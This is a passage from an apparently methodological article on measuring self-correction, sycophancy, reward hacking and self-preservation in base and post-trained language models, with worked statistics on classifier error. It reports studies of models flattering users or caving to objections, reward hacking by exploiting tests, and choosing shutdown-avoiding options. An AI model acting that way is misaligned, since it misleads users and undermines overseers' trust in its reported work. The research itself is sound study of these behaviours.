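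"Wait," is itself a strong hint, so Shah and colleagues also ran the planted mistakes without it. Accuracy was lower but still improved with pretraining. With the prompt "Wait, I made a mistake", accuracy was much higher. They found that results for plain "Wait," fit a mixture of the two:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × B + (1 − e) × A

The share of outputs that openly acknowledge a mistake is e, B is the accuracy when the prompt includes such an acknowledgment, and A is the accuracy on outputs that don't acknowledge a mistake when no hint is given. With invented values of e = 0.4, B = 0.6 and A = 0.1, the result would be 0.30. Shah and colleagues conclude that acknowledgment causes the gain. The fit is consistent with that, but they didn't control which outputs contained an acknowledgment, and those may have come from easier problems. The experiment also supplies the first word of the behavior,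 so it measures how a model continues after a prompt to reconsider, not how often it reconsiders unprompted.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Reading thousands of outputs by hand is rarely practical, so most of these studies use a classifier. Its mistakes matter most when the behavior is rare. Take an invented case in which a classifier flags 1.5% of a base model's samples as self-correction. It also flags 1% of ordinary text that contains none, and it catches 90% of real cases. The formula that corrects a judge's verdicts on chains of thought also gives the true rate, r, here:

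r = (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0056

The true rate is about 0.56%, little more than a third of the flagged share. In 10,000 samples, about 56 would be real cases, and the classifier would flag 51 of them. The other 99 flags would be false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose the 1% comes from a test in which the classifier flagged ten of 1,000 ordinary texts. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At the lower end, the true rate of self-correction would be about 1.1%. At the upper end, false alarms alone would exceed the 1.5% that the classifier flagged, so the data would be consistent with no self-correction.

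Kou and colleagues found a real case of this problem. Human experts labeled 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and its trained version, without knowing which model wrote each one. By their labels, the share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9% with training. One language-model judge's labels instead showed a fall, from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second judge's labels were close to the human ones.

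The first judge's false-alarm rate differed between the two models, so a single rate can't correct both of its figures. Even if the judge caught every real revision, it must have flagged about 25% of the base model's other sentences. At that rate, false alarms alone would have made up 21% of the trained model's sentences, but the judge flagged only 12.9%. These estimates are rough because they rest on 60 sentences, but a researcher who compares a base model with a trained one should estimate the classifier's errors separately on text from each.

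A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls when real cases are rarer. Shah and colleagues' classifier had a precision of 95% on GSM8K and caught 71% of real cases. If half of the validation examples were real cases, its false-alarm rate was about 3.7%. On a checkpoint where only 1% of outputs were real cases, its precision would be about 16%.

### Sycophancy

Two studies from late 2026 measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in base models and their post-trained versions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and the second measures how often it agrees with a user's stated opinion. The third covers personal advice, where a sycophantic answer might validate the user or avoid direct guidance. The figures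 are percentages for the base model and the final model.

| Base model | Drops a right answer | Shares the user's opinion | Sycophantic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (final model: Tülu 3) | 59.0 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

These are proper rates, but each column needs its own comparison. Each opinion question offers two positions, so a model that ignored the user would agree with them half the time. The base models are about 22 points above that. For advice, the comparison is with the benchmark's human-written answers, which the same judge scored. For dropped answers, it is with how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one when the user doesn't object, because a base model that often makes slips will lose some right answers on a second attempt anyway.

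Malformed output also complicates these tests. Yang and colleagues discarded base-model answers that drifted into made-up questions, and they scored the base models' advice only where it was coherent. The table therefore gives rates among usable answers rather than all samples.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about objections. The models they tested answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Three base models mostly kept their answers. They changed a right answer at most 20% of the time, except for Qwen2.5 on the questions where it was least certain. Every post-trained model changed its answers more often than its base model did. A fourth base model couldn't be included because it stopped answering with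 letters.

The difference in objections probably explains much of the conflict. Yao and colleagues' message contains no argument, while Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write four increasingly forceful kinds of objection, the strongest of which includes a citation. The free-form answers in their test also leave more room for slips. Whether "base models cave under pressure" is true can therefore depend on what counts as pressure.

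Yao and colleagues also tested the effect of placing a claim before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", against a control that only mentions the option, "One of the listed options is B." Across their models, the mention alone had at least half the effect of a professor's statement, so much of what looks like deference is the effect of seeing the letter. The remaining effect was small, but every base model moved further toward an option when a professor or the user endorsed it than when the prompt only mentioned it.

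They separated a claim's influence from the model's certainty. A model's lead is how far its own answer is ahead of the suggested one in log-probability, and the push is how much of that lead the claim removes. The suggested answer can win only if

push ≥ lead

For example, suppose a claim has a push of 2 on both a base model with a lead of 1 and a chat model with a lead of 4. Only the base model can change its answer to the suggested one, so the chat model would look more independent even though the claim influenced both equally. Post-training increased the leads by a factor of about two to twenty. A lower rate of changed answers after post-training is therefore weak evidence that the training reduced sycophancy.

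### Reward hacking and self-preservation

Reward hacking means passing an automatic check without doing the intended task, for instance by exploiting the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. After fine-tuning on synthetic data and then RLVR, the rate rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper labels both starting models "base", but the second had already been through post-training, so its 3% isn't a base-model rate. A classifier's false positives could also account for rates this low. The roughly tenfold increases are much stronger evidence about the later training than the starting rates are about pretraining.

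The large test that comes closest to measuring self-preservation is by Tice and colleagues, who had base models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Some of the misaligned actions involved avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, but the questions also covered deception, sycophancy and other topics, so the ordinary base model's score of 45% is not a rate of self-preservation.

Tice and colleagues averaged over eight prompt formats, made from four wordings with the answers in both orders. Otherwise, a model that always picked option A would look aligned or misaligned depending on where the researchers put the answers. When they removed most text about AI from the pretraining data, the score fell from 45% to 31%, which is good evidence that such text affects the choice. But it is much easier to get a model to pick a written option than to get it to propose avoiding shutdown unprompted,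 so a base model could pick the self-preserving option 45% of the time and almost never suggest one itself.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose someone claims that refusing harmful requests comes from pretraining, because the base model would eventually refuse anyway. The numbers used to test this claim are invented.

The researcher picks a base model whose training data ends before November 2022 and tests it on 200 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The researcher fixes three prompt formats in advance and draws 50 samples per request in each format, at a temperature of 1 and without truncation. An output counts as a refusal only if it declines the request and gives the harm as a reason, so "I don't understand" does not count.

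In the plainest format, a classifier flags 5% of the 10,000 samples for harmful requests as refusals, and 1.3% of those for harmless ones. Blind labeling of this model's outputs shows that the classifier catches 90% of real refusals and wrongly flags 1% of other outputs, for both kinds of request. The corrected rates are about 4.5% and 0.3%. The refusal rate is also higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones in the other two formats, though the rate for harmful requests ranges from 2% to 19%. The interval around each rate should be based on the variation between the 200 requests, because the 50 samples of each request are not independent tests.

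Whether a 4.5% refusal rate is enough depends on the threshold. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts for a request would include a refusal about 31% of the time, so reinforcement learning would soon have examples to reward. But the base model would still fail to refuse more than 95% of the time. The 4.5% average could also come from nine requests that the model always refuses and 191 that it never does, in which case training would have no refusals to reward on those 191.

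This evidence would support the limited claim that, under these prompts, this base model refuses harmful requests because they are harmful, refuses them far more often than similar harmless ones, and didn't need chatbot transcripts to learn to do so. It wouldn't show which training text was responsible or that pretraining explains a chat model's 90% refusal rate. A single flagged refusal in 10,000 samples wouldn't support any part of the claim, because a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of those samples even if the model never refused.
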